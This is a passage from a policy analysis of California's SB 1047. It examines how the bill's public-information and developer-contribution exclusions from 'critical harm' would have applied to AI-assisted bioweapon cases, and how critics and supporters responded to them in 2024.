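The final definition contained three exclusions, only one of which concerned publicly available information. A harm that met any of the three fell outside the bill.

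The combined-software exclusion applied when the covered model "did not materially contribute" to what the other software could do. The final text specified that "other software" included other models. A developer could use this exclusion even if the resulting information was available nowhere else.

The developer-contribution exclusion concerned the developer's own conduct, meaning its "creation, storage, use, or release" of a covered model. It removed any harm that this conduct had neither caused nor materially enabled. The main definition already required a covered model or a derivative to have caused or materially enabled the harm. The two requirements differ because a derivative can do harm without its original developer having contributed much.

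Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model until it is highly dangerous. The modified copy would usually be a derivative, so without this exclusion the harm it caused could count against the original developer. Calvin wrote that the developer should not be responsible if the bad actor "could have just as easily made a dangerous model from scratch". Taken literally, that would almost never happen, because training a covered model from scratch costs over $100 million. More realistically, the bad actor could have started from another free model and got the same result.

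Suppose two companies each release the weights of an equally capable covered model, and an attacker modifies one of them. On a but-for test, the company whose model the attacker used could argue that its release made no difference, because the attacker would otherwise have used the rival's. The public-information exclusion prevented developers from citing other covered models, but nothing in the developer-contribution exclusion ruled this argument out. A court might still have rejected it, since otherwise each company could escape by pointing to the other.

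Under the August amendments, a person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning was not a "developer" and had no obligations under the bill. If such a person made a harmless model dangerous, and the original developer had contributed nothing material, neither of them would have had a duty under SB 1047 to prevent the resulting harm, although other laws would still have applied.

The word "storage" also limited the developer's protection. If a company secured its model's weights badly and a thief took them, the company could not rely on the exclusion just because it had never released the model. Its storage of the weights might have materially enabled any harm the thief then caused.

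### The sponsors' claim about marginal risk

In the walkthrough, the sponsors came close to answering the skeptics directly when they wrote that the definition "only includes marginal risks, not bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable".

The claim goes too far as an account of the public-information exclusion alone. In the case of the trained virologist, the exclusion would not protect the developer even if the model added almost nothing. The claim is more accurate about the definition as a whole, because "materially enabled" and the developer-contribution exclusion could rule out help that made no real difference. Even then, the claim depended on courts choosing a baseline that the bill did not supply.

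"Easily googleable" was also narrower than the bill's text, which could cover a common library book that is not online. Most of what a biology student might ask a chatbot falls between a cookbook on the first page of search results and a synthesis of obscure virology papers, and the sponsors gave no example from that range.

### Who asked for the changes

Wiener had told the Privacy Committee in June that he would keep working on the exclusion, so an amendment was expected. The committee had admitted two flaws, but neither concerned the difference between specialists and ordinary people. The ordinary-person limit fitted the committee's aim of a narrow exemption, but the committee had not proposed it in its analysis.

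Calvin attributed the August amendments as a whole to conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders". He was more specific about a few of them, writing, for instance, that startups and larger companies had criticized a uniform-pricing rule that the amendments removed. He did not name a source for "ordinary person" or "materially enabled". Anthropic's July letter to Wiener had sought other changes to the definition of critical harm.

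Developers, especially those that release model weights, clearly stood to gain from "materially enabled" and the developer-contribution exclusion, so they may have asked for both. They had no such interest in the ordinary-person limit, which more likely came from the sponsors, Wiener's office or legislators who thought the June wording too generous. It is hard to do more than guess, because the Appropriations Committee took no testimony on its suspense file before the vote on 15 August.

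## How the final clause would have applied to a bioweapons case

Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court interpreted the final wording. If the bill had become law, the exclusion would have mattered twice. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to judge whether the model might materially enable a mass-casualty attack. After an attack, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties and, to win the main civil penalty, that the breach had caused death or other harm.

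The definition of critical harm was the same at both moments, but the evidence would have been different. The developer would have had test results and guesses about millions of future users, while the Attorney General would have had evidence about one attacker, perhaps including a record of that attacker's conversations with the model.

### Before release

Suppose a developer's tests had produced 500 answers that might help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could have excluded any answer whose information an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model, since harm from that information would not have been a critical harm. For the rest, it would have had to consider how much the answer would help, how likely anyone was to misuse it, and whether safeguards could prevent that.

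The bill did not require developers to sort answers this way. A cautious company could have ignored the exclusion and trained its model to refuse all 500 questions, but that would have turned away many students and researchers. The exclusion let a developer keep answering textbook questions without treating each answer as a step toward a catastrophe.

A company that relied on the exclusion would have left a record. Each year, it would have had to send the Attorney General a compliance statement giving the outcome of its assessment and the nature and size of the critical harms its model might cause or materially enable. Its test records would probably have shown which answers it had treated as public.

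A wrong judgment would not automatically have broken the law, because most of the duties required only reasonable care. The final text, available in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), listed four considerations, none of them conclusive, for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. A developer that paid 50 volunteers to look for each answer before calling it public would have had a much stronger case than one that assumed everything in its training data was public.

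### What the Attorney General would have had to show

An attack alone would not have proved a breach, since even a careful developer's model might contribute to an attack. The Attorney General would have had to show, for example, that the developer released the model despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the only danger came from public information, the exclusion would have meant that the developer had no duty under SB 1047 to guard against it.

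The next issue was causation. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would look for a but-for cause, while California courts usually ask whether someone's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. Under the standard jury instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct meets this test if a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm. The contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause.

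The but-for and substantial-factor tests usually give the same result, because conduct is normally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. They differ when two independent causes operate at once and either would have been enough. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause, but each can be a substantial factor. Similarly, if an attacker got the same crucial answer from two covered chatbots, neither developer could avoid liability just by pointing to the other. This exception is less helpful if the attacker used only one chatbot and the other was merely available, because then only one cause was operating.

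The Attorney General would also have had to identify the right comparison. According to the Judicial Council of California, the conduct in question is the wrongful act or omission. So if the developer's only breach was failing to install a filter, the court would compare the attack with what would have happened with the filter in place. A filter that the attacker could have evaded in ten minutes would have made no difference, even if the model itself had made a great one. If the breach was releasing the model at all, the court would compare the attack with what would have happened without the release.

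The attacker's own crime would not necessarily have excused the developer. Under a companion instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person was also a substantial factor in causing the harm. But both instructions are for ordinary civil suits, and "materially enabled" was the bill's own phrase, so a court might have required more help from the model than the instructions do. A supporter of the bill guessed on LessWrong that a model that halved the cost of a weapon probably wouldn't count, while one that cut it a hundredfold probably would. Under the substantial-factor test, halving the cost could be enough if the attacker could not have afforded the full price.

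### Why a dangerous model might not lose in court

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. If the chances are even, the defendant wins. This standard creates an odd mismatch between the developer's duty before release and what the Attorney General must prove afterward.

Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of success without a model and 15 percent with one. Of 100 such attackers who use the model, 15 succeed, and 10 of those would have succeeded anyway. For any one successful attack, there is only a one-in-three chance that it would have failed without the model.

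More generally, let *p* be the attacker's chance of success without the model and *q* the chance with it. If the model never causes an attack to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, the probability that a successful attack would have failed without the model is (*q* − *p*)/*q*. This is more than one half only if *q* is more than twice *p*, so on these probabilities alone, the Attorney General could prove but-for causation only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success.

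Before release, a model expected to lead to five extra mass-casualty attacks for every 100 attempts would surely pose an unreasonable risk if many people were likely to attempt one. The bill could therefore have forbidden a developer to release a model even though nobody could later prove the model's role in a particular attack.

Evidence about the individual attacker could close this gap. A chat log might show that the attacker had been stuck on one problem for a year and solved it the day after the model answered a question. The bill encouraged developers to keep such evidence by requiring them to take reasonable care that critical harms could be traced to the models behind them. But if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a home computer, the developer would have had no log.

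### Who would have had to prove that information was public

Section 500 of the California Evidence Code (2024) normally requires each party to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defense. SB 1047 did not specify whether public access was part of the Attorney General's claim or a defense for the developer.

The better argument is that the Attorney General would have had to prove that the information was not reasonably accessible to the public, because the exclusion was part of the definition of critical harm, on which the bill's duties depended. In *People v. Gott* (1994), the California Court of Appeal quoted a similar rule for criminal charges, under which the question is whether an exception is so much a part of the law that it helps define the offense. SB 1047 would have been a civil law, so the case is only an analogy.

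California's legislature has also written statutes that put the burden of proof on the party claiming an exception. Section 14207 of the California Financial Code requires anyone who claims "an exception from a definition" to prove it, and Section 112260 of the California Health and Safety Code relieves the state of having to disprove exceptions. SB 1047 had no such clause, and a developer could have argued that the legislature left it out on purpose.

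Proving that something is not available is hard. The Attorney General could have shown that, say, 50 ordinary people had looked for the information and failed to find it, but the developer might then have pointed to a single clear web page that all of them had missed. A court would have had to decide whether that page was "reasonably" accessible.

The developer might still have had to produce some of the evidence. In *DC Media Capital, LLC v. Imagine Fulfillment Servs., LLC* (2013), the California Court of Appeal restated a rule that a defendant must come forward with evidence that only the defendant knows. The rule might have applied to chat logs and unpublished test results, but hardly to the contents of the internet, which the Attorney General could also search.

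The Attorney General would have had an advantage in disputes about the clause's meaning. California courts interpret exceptions strictly, as the Court of Appeal did in *Building Profit Corp. v. Mortgage & Realty Trust* (1995), and SB 1047 instructed courts to interpret its provisions liberally to serve its purposes. The state would probably have had to prove more of the facts, but the developer would have found it harder to win on an ambiguous phrase.

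In each of the four hypothetical cases below, an attacker gets help from a covered model and then causes mass casualties with a biological weapon.

### A page that anyone can find

In the simplest case, the model repeats a clearly written page that appears near the top of any web search. The exclusion would have applied, so the developer could have disregarded the answer before release, and the Attorney General could not have based a case on it after the attack.

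The case is harder if ten public web pages contradict one another and the model identifies the correct one. An ordinary person may be unable to tell which page to trust. If so, the model's choice adds information, which may be more useful to an attacker than the page. A developer would miss this if it tested the model only by checking whether each sentence of its output appeared online.

The Attorney General would have had a good argument that the choice of method was not publicly accessible, unless an ordinary person could have checked it easily. But the choice would also have had to help the attacker materially. If the attacker could have tried all ten methods in an afternoon, knowing the right one would have saved very little time.

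### A combination of specialist papers

The exclusion would probably not apply if the model combined scattered papers into a plan that no single paper contains. The facts may all be public, but an ordinary person could not reasonably find, understand and combine them. This case is close to the example the sponsors gave in August when they explained "ordinary person".

The wording leaves open how much others' prior work would change the answer. If a specialist had already published a readable review that combined the papers in the same way, an ordinary person could read it. If the review covered most of the plan but was highly technical, a court would have had to decide whether an ordinary person could understand it with patience or would need special skill.

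The answer could also differ before release and after an attack. Before release, the developer had to consider everyone who might use the model, including beginners whom the plan would help greatly. After an attack, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the plan materially helped the attacker. The Attorney General might have failed to do so if the attacker was an experienced specialist who could have combined the papers in a week, even though the developer should not have released the model.

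In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal court in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that public facts could become dangerous once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them. The magazine answered that the material was available to "any diligent seeker", a standard that assumes more effort than SB 1047 expected of an ordinary person. The judge stressed the skill needed to recognize the relevant facts and thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, but he also found that it contained vital concepts that were not public. In a report to Congress on bomb-making instructions, the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) read the decision as depending on those nonpublic concepts, so the case offers little support for restricting public facts merely because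 someone has combined them. The department concluded that the Constitution would almost certainly protect the general publication of instructions already in the public domain. It treated help for a particular criminal differently. Someone who gives a bank's blueprints to robbers in order to help them is an accomplice if the robbery occurs, even if the blueprints came from city hall. SB 1047 fell between these situations because a chatbot answers one person at a time, but its developer usually doesn't know what that person intends.

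### Help with failed laboratory work

In the third case, the attacker already has public instructions but cannot make them work. The attacker describes the failed attempt, the model responds with questions and a possible cause, and the attacker tries again. After several rounds, the work succeeds.

An example from baking shows why this is harder to classify. A baker can read in any cookbook that bread may fail to rise because of old yeast, cold dough or too little time. If a teacher asks the baker a few questions and works out that cold dough was the cause, the baker has learned something about that particular loaf that is in no cookbook, even though the teacher may have used only facts from cookbooks.

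The exclusion covered "information that a covered model or covered model derivative outputs". In everyday English, a diagnosis is information, and on that reading the court would have to decide whether the model's particular diagnosis was public. A developer would argue that any laboratory manual gives the general causes of failure. The Attorney General would answer that the manual lists 20 possible causes and the model picked the right one. The developer should win if the model only repeated the manual's list, but the developer's argument weakens the more closely an answer fits the user's own work.

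A court could also have decided that coaching was more than information and so fell outside the exclusion. The federal statute on bomb-making instructions described in the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) refers separately to "teaching, demonstration, or information", which suggests that Congress did not think "information" alone covered teaching. SB 1047's exclusion used only "information". The federal wording is only modest support for this reading, because Congress did not write SB 1047 and may have listed all three terms simply to avoid gaps. But the rule that courts interpret exceptions strictly also supports it.

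On either reading, the developer would have had trouble relying on the exclusion for sustained, personal coaching. The skeptics' strongest argument was that text cannot replace laboratory experience. If that is true, the coaching would not have helped materially, and the developer would have won on that ground. If coaching does work, the public protocols that the attacker started from would not have protected the developer. Whether it works is an empirical question, which researchers have tried to answer with trials.

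The bill did not limit "sources" to written ones, so a developer might have argued that an ordinary person could get the same coaching by hiring a tutor or asking strangers on a forum. The argument would work for basic laboratory technique, which many tutors teach. It would work much less well for anything that would make a tutor suspicious, because an expert who would refuse to help is hardly a source that the public can use.

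### Help that a free model also gives

In the fourth case, a smaller, non-covered open-weight model gives the same help as the covered model. Non-covered models counted as public sources, so the exclusion would have applied if an ordinary person could use the smaller model on a free website, even if the help combined specialist papers.

The developer could also have argued that the covered model was not a but-for cause of the harm, because the attacker would have switched to the free model and succeeded with it. If the Attorney General had overcome the exclusion by showing that the free model was hard to use, the same evidence would have weakened this argument, at least if the attacker had no special skills.

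The clause barely covers the quality of the information. Suppose the smaller model gives the right answer three times in ten and the covered model nine times in ten. The information is literally available from both. But someone who cannot recognize the right answer gets much less from the smaller model, and the Attorney General could have argued that information mixed with so many errors is not "reasonably" accessible. SB 53 later required a "substantially similar form", according to the California State Assembly.

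Access could also depend on technical skill. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a large one may require expensive hardware, and the original version may refuse dangerous questions. If an ordinary person would have to rent computers and retrain the model to stop it refusing, the model probably would not count as an accessible source. It probably would count once someone put a version without refusals on an ordinary website.

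A developer might even have created its own public source through *distillation*, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. The bill defined a derivative as a copy of a covered model, with or without changes, and a distilled model is not a copy. If it stayed below the size or cost thresholds, it would not have been a covered model either. The developer could then have released it and claimed that any dangerous information it gave was now public.

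A court would probably have resisted that result, since it would have been instructed to interpret the bill in line with its purposes. It could have treated the release of the small model as part of the company's failure to take reasonable care with the large one. The result would have been harder to resist if an unrelated company had released the small model, because the covered model's developer would have done nothing to make the information public.

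### The dispute over "ordinary person"

The LessWrong reader who had pointed out that the bill did not exclude all public information said it excluded only what an "ordinary person" would *know*. The reader argued that in tort law, ordinary people seem to know things like the fact that ice makes roads slippery, but that much of what programmers consider basic would be beyond them. On this reading, the exclusion protected very little, and developers remained liable for much textbook knowledge.

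Another reader replied that the clause concerned access, which makes it much harder to hold a developer liable. In this reader's view, ordinary people could already get nearly all existing information from non-covered models. A developer would therefore be at risk only if its covered model did something close to new intellectual work and the harm depended on that work.

The second reader was right about the difference between knowledge and access. The text required information to be "accessible by" an ordinary person, and people can look up things they do not know. A clear web page about a disease is accessible to someone who has never heard of it.

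Still, the first reader had identified a real difficulty, because access may require some understanding. Information is probably accessible if an ordinary person can understand it after an evening of looking up jargon, but probably not if understanding it takes a degree in biology. The word "reasonably" would have left a court to draw the line between those cases.

The second reader's conclusion went too far, because the text did not require new intellectual work. A combination of facts from decades-old papers would still fall outside the exclusion if neither an ordinary person nor a freely available small model could put them together. A small model might also be able to discuss a subject without being able to give a beginner correct and usable help.

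How much the exclusion covered would have depended on how far non-covered models lagged behind covered ones. If the best free model was only slightly behind, most of what a covered model could explain would already have been public, but a wide gap would have left a great deal that the public could not get elsewhere. The gap could also change after release. The bill required developers to review their safeguards every year, and at each review a developer could have treated more answers as public as free models improved.

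The first reader also thought the law unfair to AI. If a gifted teacher made videos about bioengineering that helped thousands of students, and one viewer used them to build a weapon, the teacher would not be liable, but under SB 1047 the developer of a model that explained the subject equally well might be. The second reader answered that a model is more like a private tutor, and that if a tutor had coached someone through making a weapon, investigators would want to see what the two had discussed.

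The example is less unfair under the bill's text than it first appears. If the videos are popular and clear, an ordinary person can learn from them, so the information is public and a model that explains the same things falls within the exclusion. The model would still be treated differently from the videos if it adapted the lessons to one user's failed experiment. Even then, the developer would be liable under SB 1047 only if it had breached a duty.

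The dispute partly reflected how supporters had described the bill. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, said in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that critical harm did not include harms from AI outputs if the information was "already publicly available". This omitted the clause's reference to an ordinary person. Under that wording, a developer could have relied on any freely available virology paper, the result the sponsors had tried to prevent in August.

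Another participant concluded that if liability depended on whether ordinary people could get the information, one way to avoid it was to publish potentially harmful knowledge so clearly that anyone could understand it. That would be a public service in most of physics or computer science, but in the small part of biology that the bill was concerned with, it would increase the danger while reducing the developer's legal risk.

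### When the information had to be public

The clause did not say on what date the information had to be publicly available, and in a real case several dates would have been possible. Suppose a developer releases its model in March 2027, and in June the model gives an attacker an unpublished method. In September a scientist publishes the same method in a popular magazine. The attack takes place in December, and the trial begins in 2029.

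The most natural reading of the text uses the June date, because the exclusion refers to information that a model "outputs" and that "is" otherwise accessible, both in the present tense. The method was secret then, so the exclusion would not apply. Using the date of the attack would favor the developer, even though the magazine may have played no part in it. The date of the trial would be an even worse choice, since news reports about the attack might have made the method public by then.

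March would matter in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, which depended on what it knew or should have known when it released the model. If the method was on a popular website in March and the owner removed it in May, the information was no longer public when the model gave it to the attacker, but the developer's original judgment may still have been reasonable. A court might therefore have used the date the model gave out the information to decide whether the harm was critical, and the release date to decide whether the developer was at fault.

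### Answers that are only partly public

Most answers useful to an attacker would have mixed public and unpublished information. Suppose a model gives an attacker ten pieces of advice, nine of which anyone can find. The tenth is unpublished, and the attack would have failed without it.

A court that interpreted exceptions strictly would almost certainly have rejected a very literal reading of the exclusion, which could have protected the developer even here. The clause excluded harms that public information in a model's output had "caused or materially enabled", and nine public pieces of advice may well have materially enabled the attack. But on that reading, a developer could have protected itself by having its model surround every secret with well-known facts.

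The opposite approach would treat the answer as a single unit and deny the exclusion if any part of it was not public. That would be too harsh if the tenth piece of advice was trivial, such as how to label the attacker's notes.

A more sensible method would be to set aside the nine public pieces and ask whether the tenth materially helped. This works well when the pieces are separate, but not when their usefulness depends on how they are combined. If all ten are public and the model only puts them in the right order, setting them aside leaves nothing to assess, even though the order may have made the attack possible. A court would then have had to treat the order itself as information and ask whether an ordinary person could have found it elsewhere.

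## Whether the critics dropped the objection, June to September 2024

Hardly anyone raised these questions of interpretation while the bill was pending. The exclusion entered the text on 20 June 2024, and the "ordinary person" limit followed in August, so the letters that critics and supporters wrote that summer are a simple way to check how they responded to the exclusion. Critics could have dropped or narrowed their point about public information if they thought the exclusion answered it, or explained what was wrong with the exclusion if they thought it was badly written. The letters contain almost nothing of either kind, and the bill's defenders used the clause little more than its opponents did.

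### The coalition letter of June

The earliest of these letters, on the website of the International Center for Law & Economics, came from ten people at policy organizations, including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. The signers were probably reading the 5 June version of the bill, because the letter attacks the limited duty exemption and describes a covered model as one that passes both the computing threshold and the $100 million threshold. That version did not yet have the exclusion, but it still had the comparison with and without a covered model, which in most respects answered the skeptics more fully than the exclusion did. The signers did not mention that comparison.

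The letter's signers objected that developers would have to guarantee their models against misuse before training began, that compliance would be expensive, and that the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. The letter does not mention biological weapons. The signers had not argued that chatbots only repeat public information, so they had no such objection to drop in response to an exclusion for public information.

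One of their complaints came close to the question of a baseline. They wrote that a company that trained a model above the cost threshold would face regulation "in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a model six months later, when computing was cheaper, and face none. The comparison, and later the exclusion, would have given the first company some relief, because dangerous help that the cheaper model also gave could have stopped counting against it. The first company would still have had to keep up its safety protocol and pay for its audits.

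### Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz

On 1 July, eleven days after the exclusion entered the bill, Wiener wrote to two of the bill's loudest opponents, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) denies that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, that startups faced new liability, that companies would leave California and that the bill would in effect ban open-source releases. Y Combinator had also called some of the bill's terms vague, and Wiener invited both firms to suggest better ones.

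Wiener did not cite the exclusion, though it would have been a good example of a limit on what developers had to worry about. He relied instead on the thresholds, writing that they left out models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. The investors could learn from this which models the bill did not cover, but not which harms it excluded.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. In a section headed "SB 1047 is troublingly vague", he objected to the definition of artificial intelligence, which used terms such as "outputs" and "environments" without defining them, and to "reasonable assurance", which the bill explained only as something less than certainty.

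The exclusion's wording at the time, "otherwise publicly accessible", was at least as open to dispute, but Ramaswamy did not mention it. He had probably seen it, since he cited five other definitions from the same section of the bill. A vague exclusion can help developers, and a firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies had little reason to complain about one. A complaint might have prompted the legislature to narrow the clause, which it did within three weeks anyway.

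On biological weapons, Ramaswamy argued that making them was already a federal crime, so an AI law would bring "little marginal benefit". By "marginal" he meant what the bill added to existing law, whereas skeptics such as Kapoor and colleagues had asked what a model adds to existing risk. No wording of the exclusion could therefore have answered him. The better reply is that the criminal statutes he cited punish attackers but do not require developers to test anything before an attack.

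### Wiener and Lofgren

Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from San Jose and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, came closer to the original objection than any other critic. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models led to mass casualties or harmful weapons (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues that had built the case around marginal risk.

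Lofgren repeated the paper's doubt about the evidence but not its central question, which was what a model adds to other sources. She cited the lack of evidence and then argued that the bill dealt with hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring existing harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Kapoor and colleagues had found the research on bioweapons inconclusive. That finding supports the claim of "little scientific evidence", but it is no reason to think the risk is small.

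Lofgren also wrote that there were no standardized evaluations a developer could use to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm. The exclusion made this problem slightly worse, because a developer that wanted to rely on it would have had to measure what ordinary people could find elsewhere, and there was no standard test for that either. She did not raise this, although the exclusion had been in the bill for seven weeks.

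Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated 11 August, answered her citation by arguing that the models were becoming dangerous. Citing a Bloomberg report, he wrote that they were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability" in building biological weapons. He quoted an expert tester who had seen them go from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good", and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected them to be able to create novel pathogens soon. He did not point out that the bill already excluded harms from public information, or that he had said in May it should cover only risks well beyond those of tools like Google, though either would have been an obvious reply.

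A skeptic could accept the tester's remark and still ask whether a "quite good" model helps more than a search engine. That objection is weaker against Esvelt's forecast, because nobody can look up instructions for a pathogen that does not exist yet. But it was still a forecast, and it did not settle the case the skeptics cared about most, in which the pathogen is known and the research is published.

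Wiener also wrote that the bill addressed "hazardous capabilities", a term the June amendments had removed. His argument changed more between May and August than his critics' did. He had first defended the bill by pointing to what it excluded, but by August he was emphasizing what models could soon do.

### Letters written as the August amendments came out

On 15 August, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the amended bill, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto it if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* quotes them calling the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios" and describing methods for understanding and reducing AI risks as "still in their infancy". The amended text was not yet in print, so they could not have been reacting to it.

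Wiener replied that day that feedback from industry, academia and the public sector had shaped a strong bill, and that Congress had passed almost no technology regulation in decades, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. He discussed the amendments Anthropic had suggested but did not discuss either of the changes to the definition of critical harm.

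On 19 August, Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Their letter is a better test of whether the critics had dropped the objection, because they had studied the amendments. They credited Wiener with "great improvements", singled out the new public reporting rules, and attached a memo by the House committee's Democratic staff on the changes. They did not mention the exclusion in the letter itself.

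They did make a new argument about weapons, which was that federal rules should control the physical tools an attacker needs. They added that a California law could not stop someone from posting a modified open model in another state, where Californians could download it, so SB 1047 would have "minimal effect" on anyone trying to build such weapons.

Lofgren's letter of 7 August had not made the point about physical tools, so her argument had changed. But she and Eshoo attributed the point to the letter of 15 August, so the new limit on the exclusion cannot have prompted it. The point about physical tools is part of the half of the skeptics' case that the exclusion never addressed, that written information is not the main obstacle to an attack. If an attacker cannot get the materials, it matters much less whether the instructions were public. Still, controls on tools and duties on developers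 can work together, and a model might help an attacker get around the controls.

The point about other states assumes a baseline in which the same model would be available anyway. Wiener had already told Lofgren that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. That is a good answer for large companies but a poor one for an anonymous person who posts a modified copy. The final exclusion ruled out this baseline for legal purposes, because derivatives of covered models did not count as public sources.

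Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the House members more sharply than Wiener had. In *Setting the Record Straight*, he wrote that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical" and that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. He did not say how much more help they gave than other sources, which was what the skeptics wanted to know. The *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, dated 23 August 2024, also warned that future systems might help create such weapons.

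OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI considered biological and other mass-casualty weapons a national security matter for the federal government to regulate, so its objection would have applied however narrowly California defined critical harm. Senator Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the company "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This was a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI had objected to the state regulating such weapons at all, but the company had not claimed that the bill would punish developers for repeating public facts.

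### The business groups' last letters

The California Chamber of Commerce sent its *Floor Alert* (2024) to Assembly members on 23 August, the day after the final amendments, and its *Request for Veto* (2024) followed on 6 September. Both called the risk of biological and similar weapons "speculative". Both also objected that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns, but neither mentioned that such a campaign would have had to do damage on the same scale as the other critical harms.

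In both documents, written two weeks apart, the Chamber gave the same example in almost the same words: someone fine-tunes a model on weapons data that its original developer never used. It wrote that the developer would be liable even with no role in building the modified model. By then the developer-contribution exclusion had addressed much of this complaint, though not cases where releasing a capable model was itself material help. The Chamber ignored that amendment while still complaining about the subject it covered, so its silence about the public-information exclusion is weak evidence that the exclusion had satisfied it.

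The Chamber's information was sometimes out of date. In early August it wrote on its news site, CalChamber Alert, that developers had to make a "positive safety determination" before training. The determination had only ever been a way to claim an exemption, and the legislature had removed that exemption in June.

The internet trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups also asked for a veto, in a letter dated 27 August, according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They quoted the weapons item from the definition of critical harm but none of the exclusions that followed it. They called the harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also cited a study finding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. That finding concerns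 models acting independently and has little bearing on a person who uses information a model already contains.

R Street is the only organization represented among the signers of both this letter and the June coalition letter. The signers did not discuss weapons in June. In August, when the bill contained the exclusion, R Street joined others in dismissing the weapons item, so it had taken up the subject rather than dropped it.

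Two more trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, wrote *Request for Veto of SB 1047* on 30 August 2024. They argued that no standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse and that developers would have to anticipate every way someone might misuse a model. The exclusion reduced the number of misuses developers had to anticipate, but it gave them no way to measure the risk of the rest.

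### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic changed its position. It had more reason than most companies to care which information the bill counted as public, because its chief executive, Amodei, had based his 2023 warning to Congress on what people could not learn from public sources.

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as written, but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes it listed. It objected mainly that the state could seek large penalties over a developer's safety plan even if no harm had occurred. Wiener had told the investors three weeks earlier that a suit required a catastrophe, but Anthropic read the July text more accurately.

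Anthropic wanted developers to write and publish their own safety plans. The state would step in before a catastrophe only over missing plans, false statements or imminent catastrophic risks. If a catastrophe happened and a flaw in the plan had "materially contributed" to it, the developer would share liability. Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop the planned Frontier Model Division and the rules on uniform pricing and on checking cloud customers, and to give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents.

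Anthropic wanted the definition of critical harm to exclude military and intelligence operations that served US national security objectives, and wanted its catch-all item removed. It did not ask to change the public-information exclusion. The letter's phrase "materially contributed" resembles the bill's August phrase "materially enabled", and may have suggested the word "materially". But Anthropic's phrase was about whether a flaw in a safety plan had contributed to a catastrophe, while the bill's was about whether a model had.

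Anthropic also gave the skeptics a different answer in the letter. If the law mainly punished companies after a catastrophe, Anthropic wrote, "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk" could choose, at their own peril, not to prepare for dangers they did not believe in. A company convinced that its chatbot only repeated the internet could then save most of the cost of precautions. SB 1047's exclusion would have saved it much less, because it would still have had to test its model and pay for audits. The drawback of Anthropic's approach is that if the company were wrong, other people would die, and no penalty could make up for their deaths.

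In a second letter from Anthropic (2024), sent to Newsom on 21 August, Amodei described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He wrote that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. He credited the legislature with abolishing the Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowing enforcement before harm occurs. The benefits he listed were honest public safety plans, a clearer standard of care for developers and more research into reducing risk. He still worried about the new rules for auditors, court orders before harm occurs, and several smaller provisions, including the 72-hour deadline.

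Amodei did not mention the exclusion or its new limit. Both of Anthropic's requests about critical harm had failed, since the final definition kept the catch-all and had no exception for military operations. The company thus moved toward the bill for unrelated reasons, just as the exclusion became less generous to developers. Amodei expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years. A company with that forecast would not have expected the exclusion to put much of the danger outside the bill's scope.

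### Why the exclusion changed so few minds

Some critics may not have known what the clause said. Its supporters did little to publicize it. Wiener left it out of both his letters, and Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* listed it last. The Chamber's outdated account of the bill and NetChoice's partial quotation fit this explanation. It is less plausible for Andreessen Horowitz, whose lawyer had cited the neighboring definitions, or for Lofgren and Eshoo, who had a staff memo on the amendments.

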